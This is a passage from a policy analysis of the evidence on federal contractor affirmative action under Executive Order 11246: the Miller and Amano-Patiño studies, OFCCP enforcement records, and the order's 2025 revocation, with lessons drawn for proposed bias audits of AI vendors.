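When workplaces left contractor status, growth slowed by almost half to 0.17 points a year, which added another 0.8 points over the next five years. To test whether leaving caused the slowdown, Miller repeated the analysis with invented exit dates for the same workplaces. Growth didn't slow at those dates, so the end of the contract seems to have mattered. The longest-running estimates rise until about 16 years after the first contract, when the gain is roughly 2.4 points, though the margin of error is wide by then.

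Firms with one site were the exception and hardly responded. Leonard had found that inspectors in the 1970s were much more likely to review workplaces belonging to larger companies, so Miller takes this difference as a sign that the order worked better where enforcement was more likely. Large companies also have personnel departments that can turn a plan into new hiring procedures, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that a small AI vendor would respond to a contract clause as a large one would.

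It also helps explain why Kurtulus's estimates were so small. Kurtulus gave every firm equal weight, and one-site firms made up more than 70% of the firms in Miller's sample but only 13% of the workplaces.

Miller points out that adding 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to the Black share of the entire US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans. The order's effect was much smaller, because contractors employed only about a quarter of the workforce and some of the people they hired would have come from other employers.

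The persistence is harder to believe because only about 35% of the workplaces were still contractors a year after their first contract, so much of the five-year gain came from places with very little time under the rules. Firms reported their own contractor status on the EEO-1 form, and Amano-Patiño and colleagues note that many are unsure whether the order covers them. If a firm failed to report a contract it still had, Miller's data would show it as having left, and its continued gains would look like persistence. Reporting errors may therefore have made the gains look more durable than they were, though they can't be the full explanation, because workplaces also began to shrink around the time they left, as one would expect of firms losing business.

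### Why current status is the wrong comparison

Suppose three companies each start with 1,000 employees, 100 of them Black. Company A never gets a contract, and its Black share of employees stays at 10.0%. Company B is now a contractor, and its share has risen to 11.0%. Company C's share rose to 11.0% while it was a contractor and has reached 11.5% since it lost its contract.

The order has therefore raised the Black share by 1.0 points at B and 1.5 points at C. But a comparison by current contractor status gives an effect of only 0.25 points, the difference between B's 11.0% and the 10.75% average of A and C. Comparing C during and after its contract is even more misleading, because its Black share was higher afterward, so the contract appears to have lowered it.

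Miller measured this error with the EEO-1 data. Using records up to six years after the first contract, an equation like Kurtulus's, based on whether a workplace is currently a contractor, gives an effect of 0.051 points. Basing the equation on whether the workplace has ever been a contractor raises the estimate to 0.388 points. When the data stop in the year of the first contract, before any workplace has had time to leave contractor status, both versions give 0.141 points. The small averages in earlier studies are therefore weak evidence that the order achieved little, at least for the years before 2004.

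### Whether firms were preparing for the next contract

Former contractors might have kept hiring Black workers because they hoped to win another contract. If so, repealing the rule would end the gains.

Miller offers three pieces of evidence against this. Firms that had never held a contract did not raise their Black share before getting one, although they had the same reason to. The chance of returning the next year also fell from about 25% for workplaces that had been out for one year to about 8% for those that had been out for four, and the Black share was still growing then. Finally, the Black share had grown no faster in the meantime at workplaces that won another contract than at those that never did. The last comparison assumes that firms had some idea of their chances, which seems reasonable for a company that has decided to stop bidding. Together, the tests make anticipation an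 unlikely explanation.

### Better screening as an explanation

Miller favors the explanation that the order pushed employers to invest in better ways of choosing among applicants, which they kept using after the contract ended.

The argument starts from a standard economic model in which an employer can't see how good an applicant is and has only an imperfect signal, such as an interview or a recommendation. The employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

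estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × average for the applicant's group

The firm gives a signal more weight, *w*, when the signal is more reliable. Suppose the average applicant in both groups would score 50, and two applicants, one white and one Black, each give a signal of 80. If the firm hires mostly through its white employees' contacts, it may know more about white applicants. With *w* at 0.8 for the white applicant and 0.5 for the Black applicant, the firm estimates their scores at 74 and 65. If its cutoff is 70, it hires only the white applicant.

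Now the firm adds a job test that is equally informative about everyone, and both applicants again score 80. In Miller's model, a test of moderate quality would raise the weights to about 0.86 and 0.75. The estimates become roughly 76 and 72.5, so both applicants clear the same cutoff. The test helps the Black applicant more because the firm already knew less about that applicant.

An employer that must hire more Black workers gains more from such a test, because it needs to pick the best candidates from a group it used to pass over. Once the firm has paid to develop the test or train its recruiters, it has little reason to stop screening this way. A temporary rule can therefore change hiring permanently, and may even leave the firm better off.

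The evidence for this is indirect. Miller cites a survey analysis by economists Harry Holzer and David Neumark, who found that employers practicing affirmative action used more screening methods, including personnel specialists and job tests, than similar employers. Larger workplaces also screen more, and Miller shows that when a workplace grows by 10%, the Black share within its jobs rises by about 0.06 percentage points.

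Miller's third test uses a survey of about 3,200 employers in Atlanta, Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles in the early 1990s. If better screening helps whichever group an employer knows less about, it should help white applicants where the hiring manager is Black. Larger workplaces had a higher Black share where the hiring manager was white, and a lower one at the 190 or so workplaces where the hiring manager was Black. This fits the prediction, but hiring through friends is a simpler explanation. A small business that hires its manager's friends will mostly employ people of the manager's race, and as it grows it has to hire more widely, so its workforce becomes more like the city's population. That would produce the same pattern even if the firm never got better at judging applicants.

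Miller lacks the data to rule out several other mechanisms. Managers may have dropped their prejudices after working with more Black colleagues. New Black employees may have recommended people they knew or made the workplace more attractive to other Black applicants. Some may have become managers who hired differently. The cost of firing people could explain why the gains lasted, but not why they grew. Miller also has no data on who was hired and who left, so some of the growth may reflect Black employees staying longer.

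How far the result applies to AI depends partly on which mechanism produced it. A vendor that hires testers and collects test data to pass a bias audit will still have both after the requirement ends, much as an employer keeps its job test. But software has no equivalent of employees who recommend their friends, so if referrals caused the growth, contractors' experience is a poor guide to what vendors would do.

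Other evidence on persistence is mixed. Conrad Miller cites a study by Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal of police departments that courts had ordered to hire by racial quota. After the orders ended, the gains in Black employment stayed but stopped growing. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv paid the "firms" in an experiment a subsidy for hiring from the group they had been avoiding. The subsidy almost eliminated discrimination, but discrimination returned to its original level when the payments stopped, unless they had lasted a long time. Conrad Miller's estimates also suggest more persistence after longer exposure. Workplaces that left contracting more than six years after entering it kept about four-fifths of their yearly growth afterward, compared with a little over half for the others, but the estimates are too imprecise to put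 much weight on the difference.

### No effect found after 2001

Amano-Patiño and colleagues used payroll records from 18 states and the District of Columbia for 2001 to 2014. States collect these records for unemployment insurance, and they link individual workers to their employers. The researchers matched them by name and address to the government's database of contracts and to OFCCP's records of compliance reviews. The matched data improve on the EEO-1 data because they don't rely on firms to report their own contractor status, and they include the value of each contract, new hires and earnings.

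Matching names and addresses will miss some contractors, which then look like firms without contracts. To avoid this, the researchers compared firms that had won their first contract with firms that would win one later. They also used a newer estimator that doesn't compare workplaces newly under the rules with those already under them.

They studied three events: winning a first contract, first holding a contract of $50,000 or more (which required an affirmative action plan), and undergoing a compliance review. The analysis of the second event compares firms with at least 50 employees on either side of the $50,000 threshold, so it separates the effect of the plan from that of doing government work. The table gives the estimated change in the Black share of employees after five years, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

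| Event | Black share before | Change after five years (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contract | 5.6% | +0.07 | −0.20 to +0.34 |
| First contract requiring a plan | 8.6% | −0.20 | −0.53 to +0.13 |
| Compliance review | 10.5% | −0.18 | −0.67 to +0.31 |

None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no clear gain for Hispanic workers, women or minorities as a whole.

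According to the paper, the three events raised the minority share by at most 0.653%, 0.324% and 0.404%. Its tables show that these figures are percentage points, not relative changes. For a first contract, the largest estimate is 0.30 points with a standard error of 0.18, so the top of the 95% confidence interval is 0.30 + 1.96 × 0.18, or 0.65 points. From a starting share of 18.3%, that is a relative increase of up to 3.6%. The equivalent upper limits for the plan and the compliance review are about 1.5% each.

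The same confusion affects the paper's comparison with Miller. The paper says its upper limits for Black workers are 100 times smaller than Miller's estimates. In the same units, its upper limit after five years is 0.34 points and Miller's estimate is 0.88, less than three times as large. Even this difference overstates the conflict, because the workplaces in the newer study started with a much smaller share of Black employees. Relative to the starting share, the upper limit is an increase of 6.1% and Miller's estimate is an increase of 6.5%, so the first test only just excludes an effect of the size Miller found.

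The test of the plan requirement is much stronger evidence. Its upper limit after five years is 0.13 percentage points, or about 1.5% of the starting share. The test is also closer to what Miller measured, since Miller counts only firms large enough to need a plan as contractors.

### A closer look at the $50,000 line

Amano-Patiño and colleagues checked this result with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A firm with a $52,000 contract probably differs little from one with a $48,000 contract, except that it has to write a plan. Among about 2,600 workplaces whose first contracts were worth $25,000 to $75,000, they found no significant difference in the Black share of employees or new hires, or in the earnings gap between Black and white workers.

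Census Bureau confidentiality rules allowed publication of only the sign and statistical significance of each estimate. Readers therefore can't tell whether an insignificant estimate is a precise zero or too noisy to show anything, and with so few workplaces, noise is quite possible. The same limit applies to the earnings results from the event studies. The design also tests the order where it was probably weakest, because inflation had cut the threshold's real value to less than a fifth of its 1968 level and more than 70% of these workplaces were no longer contractors five years later.

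The number of firms jumps at contract values of exactly $50,000, the threshold for requiring a plan, and to a lesser extent at other round figures. If firms had found the plan burdensome, many would have bid just under $50,000 to avoid it. The researchers suggest that firms either didn't know about the requirement or didn't find it costly. If the plan cost almost nothing, it is unlikely to have changed how firms hired.

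Of the things this research examined, compliance reviews most resemble an outside audit. OFCCP reviewed about 1% of contractors a year, and firms could not predict when they would be reviewed, so the researchers treated the timing as random. Black workers' share of employees did not rise after a review. The minority share of new hires fell by a statistically significant 2.9 percentage points in the fourth year. But the researchers made 48 such estimates for the years after a review, and one would expect two or three to look significant by chance, so the drop isn't good evidence that reviews backfired.

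A 2025 revision of *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* again finds no positive effect and extends the result to earnings. It also reports a "disconnect" at reviewed workplaces between complying with the law as written and making changes that affect the workforce. This is a serious concern for bias audits, because a vendor could likewise produce every required document without improving its system.

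### Why the two studies disagree

The newer study's choice of states could help explain the different results, because it leaves out New York, Texas, Illinois, California and most of the South, where many Black Americans live. It also includes many small employers, which barely responded even in Miller's data. The difference in estimators is a less likely explanation. Amano-Patiño and colleagues tried a version of Miller's method on their own data and again found no effect, and they argue that the older method tends to understate effects.

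In slides from August 2023, Amano-Patiño, Contractor and Aramburu tested this more directly by applying Miller's method to later years of EEO-1 forms, the same kind of data Miller used. The effect was smaller for 1990 to 2004 and disappeared for 2001 to 2014. The new payroll data and the new estimator therefore can't be the main reasons for the conflict. The forms cover the whole country, so the choice of states probably isn't a main reason either, unless the researchers limited this test to the same states.

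They conclude that the order stopped working, but another possibility follows from Miller's findings. If one spell under the order has lasting effects, a second may add little. A firm that held a contract from 1985 to 1988 and won another in 2006 would have a first contract date of 1985 in Miller's data. In data that begin in 2001, it would seem to enter contracting for the first time in 2006, long after it changed its hiring. The later the data begin, the more of these firms will look like newcomers and the smaller the measured effect will be, which is the pattern in the slides.

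Researchers could test this explanation by using EEO-1 forms from the 1990s to remove firms that had already been contractors. Some evidence already counts against it. Amano-Patiño and colleagues repeated their analysis for firms whose Black, minority or female share was below 80% of the local benchmark for at least one category of workers, and again found no effect, though they report this result only in words. Those firms still had room to improve, even if they had held contracts before. Earlier contracts may explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

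Amano-Patiño and colleagues blame weak enforcement and point to cuts in OFCCP's staff, but they overstate how well their results support this explanation. If a compliance review doesn't change whom a firm hires, more reviews of the same kind won't help much. The threat of more frequent reviews might still make every contractor more careful, but a comparison of reviewed firms with other contractors can't detect that. Miller's results also fit poorly with the enforcement explanation, because they show larger effects than earlier studies had found for the years after the Reagan administration's cuts.

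If Miller is right about screening, the order may also have had less effect by 2001 because more employers already had the personnel departments and standard job tests it encouraged. Neither study tests this, but it would explain why the effect faded even among firms that were still short of their benchmarks.

### Whether the effects outlast the rule

Miller's results imply that a workplace can keep improving for more than a decade after its obligation ends. Amano-Patiño and colleagues did not study firms leaving contracting, so their findings don't contradict this. They found no initial gain among firms that entered after 2001, so those firms had no gain to preserve. The order may have permanently changed the firms it reached early but had almost no effect on those it reached late.

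This suggests that AI audits would produce the largest gains at a vendor's first serious test, when it builds methods it didn't have before. Those gains would be less secure than an employer's, because a vendor can replace a tested model in a few months, while a workforce turns over slowly.

Even Miller's study offers little evidence of what happens when a government abolishes the rule for everyone. The workplaces in that study left contracting one at a time, while the order still applied to many of their competitors and personnel managers still learned its methods as part of their job. Since the order was revoked in January 2025, former contractors have had neither of those influences to encourage them to keep using its methods.

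## Enforcement records: how often contractors were inspected and punished

Few federal contractors faced an inspection after the 1970s, and almost none lost the right to government work. The government debarred only 43 companies up to 2001, according to figures Miller cites, although more than 500,000 had held contracts since 1972. About half of the 43 had refused to write an affirmative action plan or hand over personnel data. Around 60% later regained the right to bid, typically after nine or ten months.

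In 1990, Leonard blamed weaker enforcement under Reagan for the loss of the order's effects after 1980. Amano-Patiño and colleagues, who found no effect after 2001, also blame weaker enforcement. The enforcement records only partly support these explanations.

### Thirteen agencies, 1965 to 1978

At first, the agencies that bought from contractors also inspected them. Thirteen of these agencies, including the Defense Department, were each responsible for certain industries, and a Labor Department office tried to coordinate them. Miller notes that the scope and quality of their work varied widely.

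Federal agencies carried out 10,647 inspections in 1976 alone. That year they reviewed 11% of contractors on average, and the Defense Department reviewed 24%, according to US Commission on Civil Rights figures cited by Leonard. In 1977 the Defense Department had one staff member for every 42 contractor facilities. By 2016 OFCCP had 615 positions for about 200,000 establishments, or one for every 325.

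Inspections rarely led to punishment, even in these years. Before penalizing a firm, an agency sent a "show-cause notice" requiring it to explain why proceedings should not begin. Agencies sent one after only 1% to 4% of reviews, and between a third and half of the notices concerned basic paperwork failures, such as having no plan. No contractor outside construction lost its eligibility for federal contracts until 1974. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 1975 that contractors might conclude the agencies did not intend to enforce the order.

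Leonard writes that enforcement became more aggressive after 1973, with more debarments and more back pay. But the early back pay figures are hard to trust. Leonard reports that 91 settlements in 1973 and 1974 totaled $54 million, an average of $63 per person, which would mean more than 850,000 recipients.

### Consolidation and the cuts of the 1980s

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter moved the agencies' inspectors into OFCCP, which then had a staff of about 1,700. In 1980 it obtained $9.2 million in back pay for 4,336 people, or about $2,100 each.

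The Reagan administration cut OFCCP's staff by half. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) reports that OFCCP nevertheless carried out more reviews, by making them quicker and less intrusive. Penalties became much rarer. The government debarred 13 contractors in fiscal years 1977 to 1980 and four in the following five years. The number of people receiving back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986. OFCCP also became less likely to insist on a conciliation agreement, in which a firm promises specific remedies, after finding a violation. The share of violations that led to one fell from 49% in 1980 to 33% in 1985.

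In 1982 the administration also proposed cutting the number of companies required to write plans from about 16,767 to 4,143. That proposal failed, so the written duties stayed much the same, but companies became less likely to be penalized for ignoring them.

### From the 1990s to the end of the order

Staff and inspections did not recover in the 1990s. GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* (1995), which examined how well OFCCP selected contractors for review, found that completed reviews fell by a third between fiscal years 1989 and 1994, to about 4,100, and that funding and staff had also declined. In 1996 OFCCP had 835 employees, still about half the 1978 level.

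Staff fell by another 28% between 2001 and 2010, but reviews still averaged 4,500 a year and peaked at 6,529 in 2004.

In December 2010 OFCCP stopped using abbreviated checks and began examining the full plan of every contractor it selected. The number of reviews fell by 47% in five years. GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016) gives the results for suppliers and service firms, but not for construction. The share of reviews that found any violation rose from 17% in 2010 to 33% in 2012, which may have been due to the closer checks, then fell back to 17% by 2015. Findings of discrimination fell from 71 to 32 a year.

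| Fiscal years | Staff | Reviews | Back pay | Debarments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–80 | 1,700 (1978) | 10,647 (1976) | $9.2 million for 4,336 people (1980) | 13 (1977–80) |
| 1981–86 | About half the 1978 level | Rising | 499 people (1986) | 4 (1981–85) |
| 1989–96 | 835 (1996) | About 4,100 (1994) | – | – |
| 2001–10 | Down 28% | 4,500 a year on average | $34.5 million for over 9,000 people (2004) | – |
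| 2010–16 | 755 (2011), 615 (2016) | 4,445 (2010), 2,345 (2015) | $59 million for about 107,000 people (2010–15) | Under one a year |

A dash means no comparable figure is available. Back pay from 2010 to 2015 averaged about $550 per person. Prices had nearly tripled since 1980, so after inflation the average payment was worth less than a tenth of the 1980 average. OFCCP's budget stayed near $105 million from 2011 to 2016, while the agency lost almost a fifth of its staff.

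In 2022, Amano-Patiño and colleagues mentioned a recent budget increase and new policies to improve compliance. These had little time to change anything before the order ended in January 2025.

### The odds of a review

If inspectors choose a share *p* of workplaces at random each year, the chance that a workplace is reviewed at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In one large panel of firms, the average spell as a contractor lasted 5.9 years. Miller puts the share of establishments reviewed in 2004 at about 1%. At that rate, the chance of a review during an average spell is 1 − 0.99^5.9, or roughly 6%. The table repeats the calculation for other published rates.

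| Share reviewed each year | Where the rate comes from | Chance of any review in 5.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | OFCCP, 2004 | 6% |
| 2% | OFCCP, 2015 | 11% |
| 11% | All agencies, 1976 | 50% |
| 24% | Defense Department, 1976 | 80% |

The number of OFCCP inspections fell by almost two-thirds between 2004 and 2015, from 6,529 to 2,345. The two OFCCP rates seem to show a rise, so they must be percentages of different totals. Dividing both counts by the 200,000 establishments that GAO says OFCCP was responsible for gives a rate that falls from 3.3% to 1.2%, though GAO's omission of construction accounts for some of that fall. The chance of a review during an average spell was therefore between 6% and 18%, depending on the year and the total used.

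The 80% for the Defense Department is probably too high, because its inspectors did not choose workplaces at random. If they had reviewed a random 24% of workplaces every year, three-quarters would have had a review within five years. Leonard found records of reviews for only 23% of defense contractors' workplaces between 1975 and 1979. Many records were missing, and about half of those on file lacked the number needed to match them to a workplace. Even double that 23% is far below three-quarters, though, so inspectors must have returned to some workplaces and never visited others.

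Large companies faced much higher odds of review than these, because OFCCP reviewed each workplace separately. If each workplace had a 1% chance of review per year, a company with 20 workplaces had an 18% chance of at least one review in any given year and a 69% chance over 5.9 years. An industry group told GAO that its members, with hundreds of locations, went through several reviews a year. This may partly explain why Miller found gains at companies with several sites and almost none at companies with one.

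The expected penalty was small for a single workplace. Between 2010 and 2015, only 1.7% of reviews found discrimination, and back pay averaged about $164,000 per finding. With an 11% chance of a review, the expected back pay over an average spell was a little over $300. OFCCP estimated that writing a new plan cost $3,000 to $4,000. A company that cared only about back pay had little reason to write a good plan. But most companies also had to consider legal fees, their reputation, and the risk that a review would prompt a lawsuit under Title VII.

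### Reviews before the contract

Before 1978, regulations required a compliance review before an agency awarded any contract of $1 million or more, regardless of the size of the workplace. By 2013 the threshold was $10 million, according to Miller. It had risen much faster than prices, unlike the $50,000 threshold for a plan, so the government was checking fewer large contractors in advance.

Every contract above the threshold called for a pre-award review, so a firm could not count on luck to avoid one. The government also had more power before the award, because it could delay the contract until the firm fixed a problem. An ordinary review might come years later, when the strongest threat left was debarment. OFCCP officials told GAO that they avoided debarment because a firm without contracts no longer has to follow the rules that protect its workers.

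The agencies made little use of this advantage. Leonard cites findings by GAO and the Commission on Civil Rights that the agencies did not pursue pre-award reviews or delay awards forcefully or consistently. This is a warning for the AI proposal, which depends on a check before purchase. An agency that urgently wants a system has a reason to rush the audit, and its own staff may not be the best people to decide whether the vendor has passed.

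### How inspectors chose workplaces

With so few inspections, it mattered a great deal which workplaces were inspected. The economists James Heckman and Kenneth Wolpin studied this in *Does the Contract Compliance Program Work?* (1976), using reviews in 1972 at 1,185 workplaces in the Chicago area. According to Leonard's *Affirmative Action as Earnings Redistribution* (1984), they found that a workplace's size, minority employment and recent change in minority employment did not affect its chance of being reviewed. Heckman and Wolpin found "no evidence of a systematic government policy for reviewing contractor firms".

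The Chicago study also found that contracts went to less discriminatory firms. Butler and Heckman (1977), in *The Government's Impact on the Labor Market Status of Black Americans*, explain how this could happen without any official intending it. If the government buys from the lowest bidder, and firms that refuse to hire capable Black workers have higher costs, contracts will tend to go to firms that discriminate less. Contractors would then employ more Black workers even if the order had no effect.

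Leonard examined which workplaces were chosen for review, using a larger sample of 7,968 workplaces in industries that the Defense Department monitored. The table shows how many had a recorded review between 1975 and 1979.

| Type of workplace in 1974 | Number | Share with a review |
|---|---|---|
| No Black men | 1,773 | 11% |
| 10–20% Black men | 911 | 30% |
| No women | 74 | 0% |
| 35–40% women | 404 | 30% |
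| Up to 50 employees | 702 | 3% |
| 750–1,000 employees | 372 | 45% |

Workplaces with few women or minority men were less likely to be reviewed, the opposite of what we would expect if inspectors had been looking for the most obvious discrimination. Size explains some of this, since small workplaces are more likely to have no women or no Black men. But the pattern remained after Leonard adjusted for size, industry and region. It was weaker within the six largest cities, where local differences in population matter less, though inspectors there still tended to pass over workplaces with no women.

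Workplaces with many professional and managerial jobs were more likely to be reviewed, which leads Leonard to suggest that the program's real aim was to move good jobs to women and minorities. Interviews in the same paper suggest a simpler reason. OFCCP had formal systems for finding workplaces with few women or minorities, but officials said they had never really used these systems. One inspector, who had a summer place by the beach, said he reviewed workplaces near the ocean in summer. Managers judged inspectors by the number of reviews they completed, and the fastest reviews were at large firms with orderly records and a good history.

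Reviews seem to have worked about as well at the workplaces that inspectors neglected, so inspectors missed chances to raise Black men's employment. Leonard found that a review raised it about as much where Black men made up less than 3% of employees as it did elsewhere.

Decades later, OFCCP was still poor at choosing which contractors to inspect. In 1995 GAO found that OFCCP combined all minority groups in its first analysis of a workforce, so a firm that hired many Asian workers and no Black workers could pass. A bias audit that compares white people with everyone else could also miss the exclusion of a single minority group.

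By 2016 OFCCP was sorting its list of candidates for review by criteria such as alphabetical order, number of employees or contract expiration date. This had some legal basis, because the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, requires an agency to choose firms by neutral criteria unless it has specific evidence of a violation. But GAO points out that these criteria had no known connection to the risk of discrimination. The selection was also not random, so OFCCP could not use the results to estimate how many contractors were breaking the rules. OFCCP had tried to build a model to predict violations, but the model proved useless, partly because its data came from earlier reviews that the agency had not chosen at random.

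*Effects of Federal Antidiscrimination and Affirmative Action Enforcement Audits*, the plan for a study funded by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, describes the selection in 2012 as random. The study compares about 111,000 eligible establishments to see whether selection for a review changed their share of women and minorities over the next four years. If GAO is right, that comparison is less reliable than one based on a true lottery, and the same doubt applies to the finding by Amano-Patiño and colleagues that reviews after 2000 had no effect. Selecting firms alphabetically probably does little harm to either study, because a firm's name is unlikely to affect whom it hires, but selecting them by size or contract value could do more harm.

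Requiring every vendor to complete an audit before a sale would avoid some of these problems, because nobody would have to choose which vendors to test. The problems would return with any later checks on systems already in use.

### What the reviews achieved

Reviews appear to have raised Black employment in the 1970s. Leonard found that over six years, employment grew 7.9% more for Black men and 6.1% more for Black women at reviewed contractors than at others. These figures are less certain because inspectors chose workplaces for review in an odd way. If they favored firms with good records, some of those firms would have hired more Black workers even without a review.

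Kalev and Dobbin compared reviews with lawsuits over a longer period. They surveyed more than 800 workplaces about past reviews and Title VII lawsuits, and matched the answers to the workplaces' EEO-1 reports from 1971 to 2002. They then measured how the proportions of white women, Black women and Black men in management changed at each workplace after its first review or first lawsuit.

Both reviews and lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups, but the gains after reviews were larger and lasted longer. Workplaces first reviewed in the 1970s still showed gains in the 1990s. Gains after first reviews in the 1980s were smaller and faded sooner, and reviews in the 1990s did no better. The effect of lawsuits hardly changed from decade to decade.

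Kalev and Dobbin argue that a lawsuit gives a company a reason to avoid the next one, while a thorough review changes how it recruits and promotes. Miller similarly describes contractors that keep their screening methods after the contract ends. If Kalev and Dobbin are right, an AI audit will do more good if it changes how a vendor builds and tests its products than if it only threatens a penalty.

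The study has some weaknesses. It includes only workplaces that still existed in the 1990s, and it relies on managers to report events from up to thirty years earlier. The companies that inspectors reached first may also have had the most room to improve.

GAO interviewed contractors about reviews that OFCCP's Chicago office had begun in 1980. Half said they had found Executive Order 11246 beneficial (*The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' Enforcement of Executive Order 11246*, 1982). The changes contractors suggested included less paperwork.

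By 2015 it was unclear whether many contractors were even keeping up with the paperwork. Every covered firm had to write a plan within 120 days of starting its contract and update it each year, but OFCCP could check this only by reviewing the firm. When it asked selected establishments for their plans, almost 85% failed to send them within the 30 days allowed, though some got extensions. A firm with a current plan on file could probably have sent it within a few days. GAO recommended that OFCCP collect plans electronically or have contractors certify them, and in 2022 OFCCP began requiring contractors to certify each year, through an online portal, that they had plans. These certifications are the firms' own claims and don't show whether the plans are any good.

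A clean review was not strong evidence of compliance either. In fiscal year 2012, OFCCP found in internal checks that 26% of closed cases had errors serious enough to affect whether the inspector could detect discrimination. It reported reducing that figure to 2% by 2016. The agency had about 433 inspectors in 2015, who completed between five and six reviews each, and a quarter of those reviews included a site visit. Cases in which the agency found discrimination took more than four years on average. Few vendors could wait that long for a verdict on an AI system, which would probably be obsolete by then.

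### Whether weaker enforcement explains the fading effects

The best evidence that enforcement mattered comes from the early 1980s, when penalties and the effects of the order declined together. Kalev and Dobbin add to this evidence by showing that lawsuits did not lose their effect when reviews did. Both should have lost it if the only cause was that the worst discrimination was gone.

OFCCP carried out more inspections in those years, so the number of inspections cannot be the main cause. The important changes were in how thorough the reviews were and what followed them. Kalev and Dobbin cite a survey by Ronald Edwards, which found that the severity of a penalty did more than the likelihood of getting caught to make managers comply with antidiscrimination law. Doubling the number of AI audits may therefore achieve little if a bad result has no consequences.

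The lack of any effect after 2001 may mean that other employers had caught up with contractors. In Kalev and Dobbin's survey, 20% of workplaces that had never been contractors wrote affirmative action plans anyway, while 7% of those that had to write them never did. As the same practices spread, the gap between contractors and other firms would close even if the order had done lasting good. This explanation does not fit Leonard's figures for the early 1980s, when the gap closed because contractors slowed their hiring of Black men and other employers did not speed theirs up.

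Many contractors complied only on paper. Of the 24 contractors GAO interviewed for its 2016 report, 20 used outside consultants or lawyers to help them understand the rules and write their plans. A plan that a consultant writes to satisfy an inspector may not affect the people who do the hiring. But paper compliance was also a problem in the 1970s, when Leonard found that 17% of contractors did not seem to realize they were contractors. It can explain a decline only if the problem got worse, and no one has measured whether it did.

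Measurement error could also make a steady effect look as if it were fading. Former contractors that keep their gains, as Miller found they do, raise the average for non-contractors. Suppose the order permanently adds one percentage point to the Black share of a contractor's workforce. The measured gap is 0.9 points if 10% of the firms in the comparison group are former contractors, but only 0.6 points if 40% are. The number of former contractors rose every year after 1965, so later studies would find smaller effects for this reason alone.

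Another set of results fits poorly with the enforcement explanation. The economists William Rodgers and William Spriggs, whose 1996 study Kalev and Dobbin describe, found that being a contractor was associated with 0.83 percentage points more Black employment in 1982 and 1.36 points more in 1992. OFCCP had far fewer staff in 1992 than in the late 1970s, and its reviews were declining. The study compares different firms in the same year, so the larger gap may reflect which firms held contracts, but the results still don't suggest that the program had stopped working for lack of enforcement.

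Weaker penalties and shallower reviews probably explain part of the decline in the early 1980s. They do not explain later results well, because Miller finds gains long after the cuts, and Amano-Patiño and colleagues find none even at workplaces that OFCCP inspected. It is therefore too simple to say that the order worked until the government stopped enforcing it.

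## The legal record: an order revoked and the duties that remained

OFCCP's enforcement had been shrinking for decades when President Trump ended most of it on 21 January 2025. He could do this by executive order because Congress had never written the contractor rules on race and sex into law. Contractors' duties toward workers with disabilities and veterans come from statutes and are still in force, although the Labor Department removed the numerical goal for employing people with disabilities in 2026.

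### Orders, regulations and statutes

A statute is a law that Congress passes, and a president cannot cancel it alone. A regulation is a detailed rule that an agency writes under authority from Congress or the president. To change a regulation, the agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can withdraw it immediately.

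President Johnson's 1965 order set terms for agencies to include in their contracts and directed the labor secretary to write regulations, which eventually filled 86 pages. Under federal law, a president may at any time take back a power delegated to a department head. Once Trump revoked the order, the regulations had no authority behind them and nobody could enforce them. They stayed on the books for another 21 months while the Labor Department went through the formal steps of removing them.

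### How the order lasted almost sixty years

Congress let the program continue but never required a future president to keep it. According to OFCCP, an early draft of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 would have authorized the president to act against discrimination by contractors, but Congress left that provision out. In 1972 it rejected amendments that would have curbed affirmative action under the order.

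The most serious threat came in 1985, when Attorney General Edwin Meese backed a draft order that would have ended the requirement for numerical goals. Labor Secretary William Brock opposed it, as did civil rights groups, members of Congress from both parties and the National Association of Manufacturers, which represented many of the companies under the rules. President Reagan never signed the draft, though budget cuts weakened the program.

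Large employers had reasons to defend the goals. They had built personnel departments around them, and an approved plan gave some protection against lawsuits by white men. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had a policy of rejecting complaints about decisions a company made under such a plan.

By 2022 even critics thought the order was safe from revocation. Ondray Harris, a former OFCCP director, asked a conference of conservative lawyers which president would want to be known for ending a nondiscrimination rule. He complained that an executive order, which ought to be temporary, had in effect become a law that Congress never passed. David McFadden recalls the speech in *"Contradictory to Our Country's Laws"* (2025), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation.

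Trump revoked the order a little over two years after that speech. Under the replacement, Executive Order 14173, OFCCP had to stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action and stop encouraging them to balance their workforces by race or sex. Contractors also had to certify that they obeyed federal antidiscrimination law. Three days later the acting labor secretary told staff to halt all investigations under the old order. Business support had weakened since 1985, at least among those who commented on the repeal. OFCCP reports that commenters representing contractors generally agreed that the rules were an unnecessary burden.

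### The Labor Department's four grounds

The Labor Department proposed removing the regulations in July 2025 and received 917 comments. It published the final rule on 21 August 2026, effective 26 October. OFCCP argued that the revocation had left the regulations without authority and that this alone justified removing them. It also argued that the affirmative action rules violated the Constitution and civil rights law, that Congress had never authorized much of the program, and that ending it would save money without increasing discrimination.

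Even a labor lawyer who supported the old order agreed that the regulations had to be rescinded once it was revoked. A court reviewing the repeal may therefore never need to rule on the other three grounds. Those grounds matter more for the future, because a president who wanted to restore the old rules would have to answer them.

One opponent, the union National Nurses United, did dispute the first ground. It argued that Congress had given contractors' affirmative action plans the standing of law in 1972. A statute from that year requires an agency to give an employer a full hearing before canceling or denying a contract over equal opportunity, if the government has already accepted the employer's plan.

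OFCCP replied that this provision restricts agencies and does not require anyone to write a plan. Congress can approve an agency's unauthorized action afterwards, but only in explicit terms. OFCCP cited a court ruling on a federal eviction ban. Congress had temporarily extended the ban, but the court held that the extension did not endorse the issuing agency's claim that it had the power to impose one.

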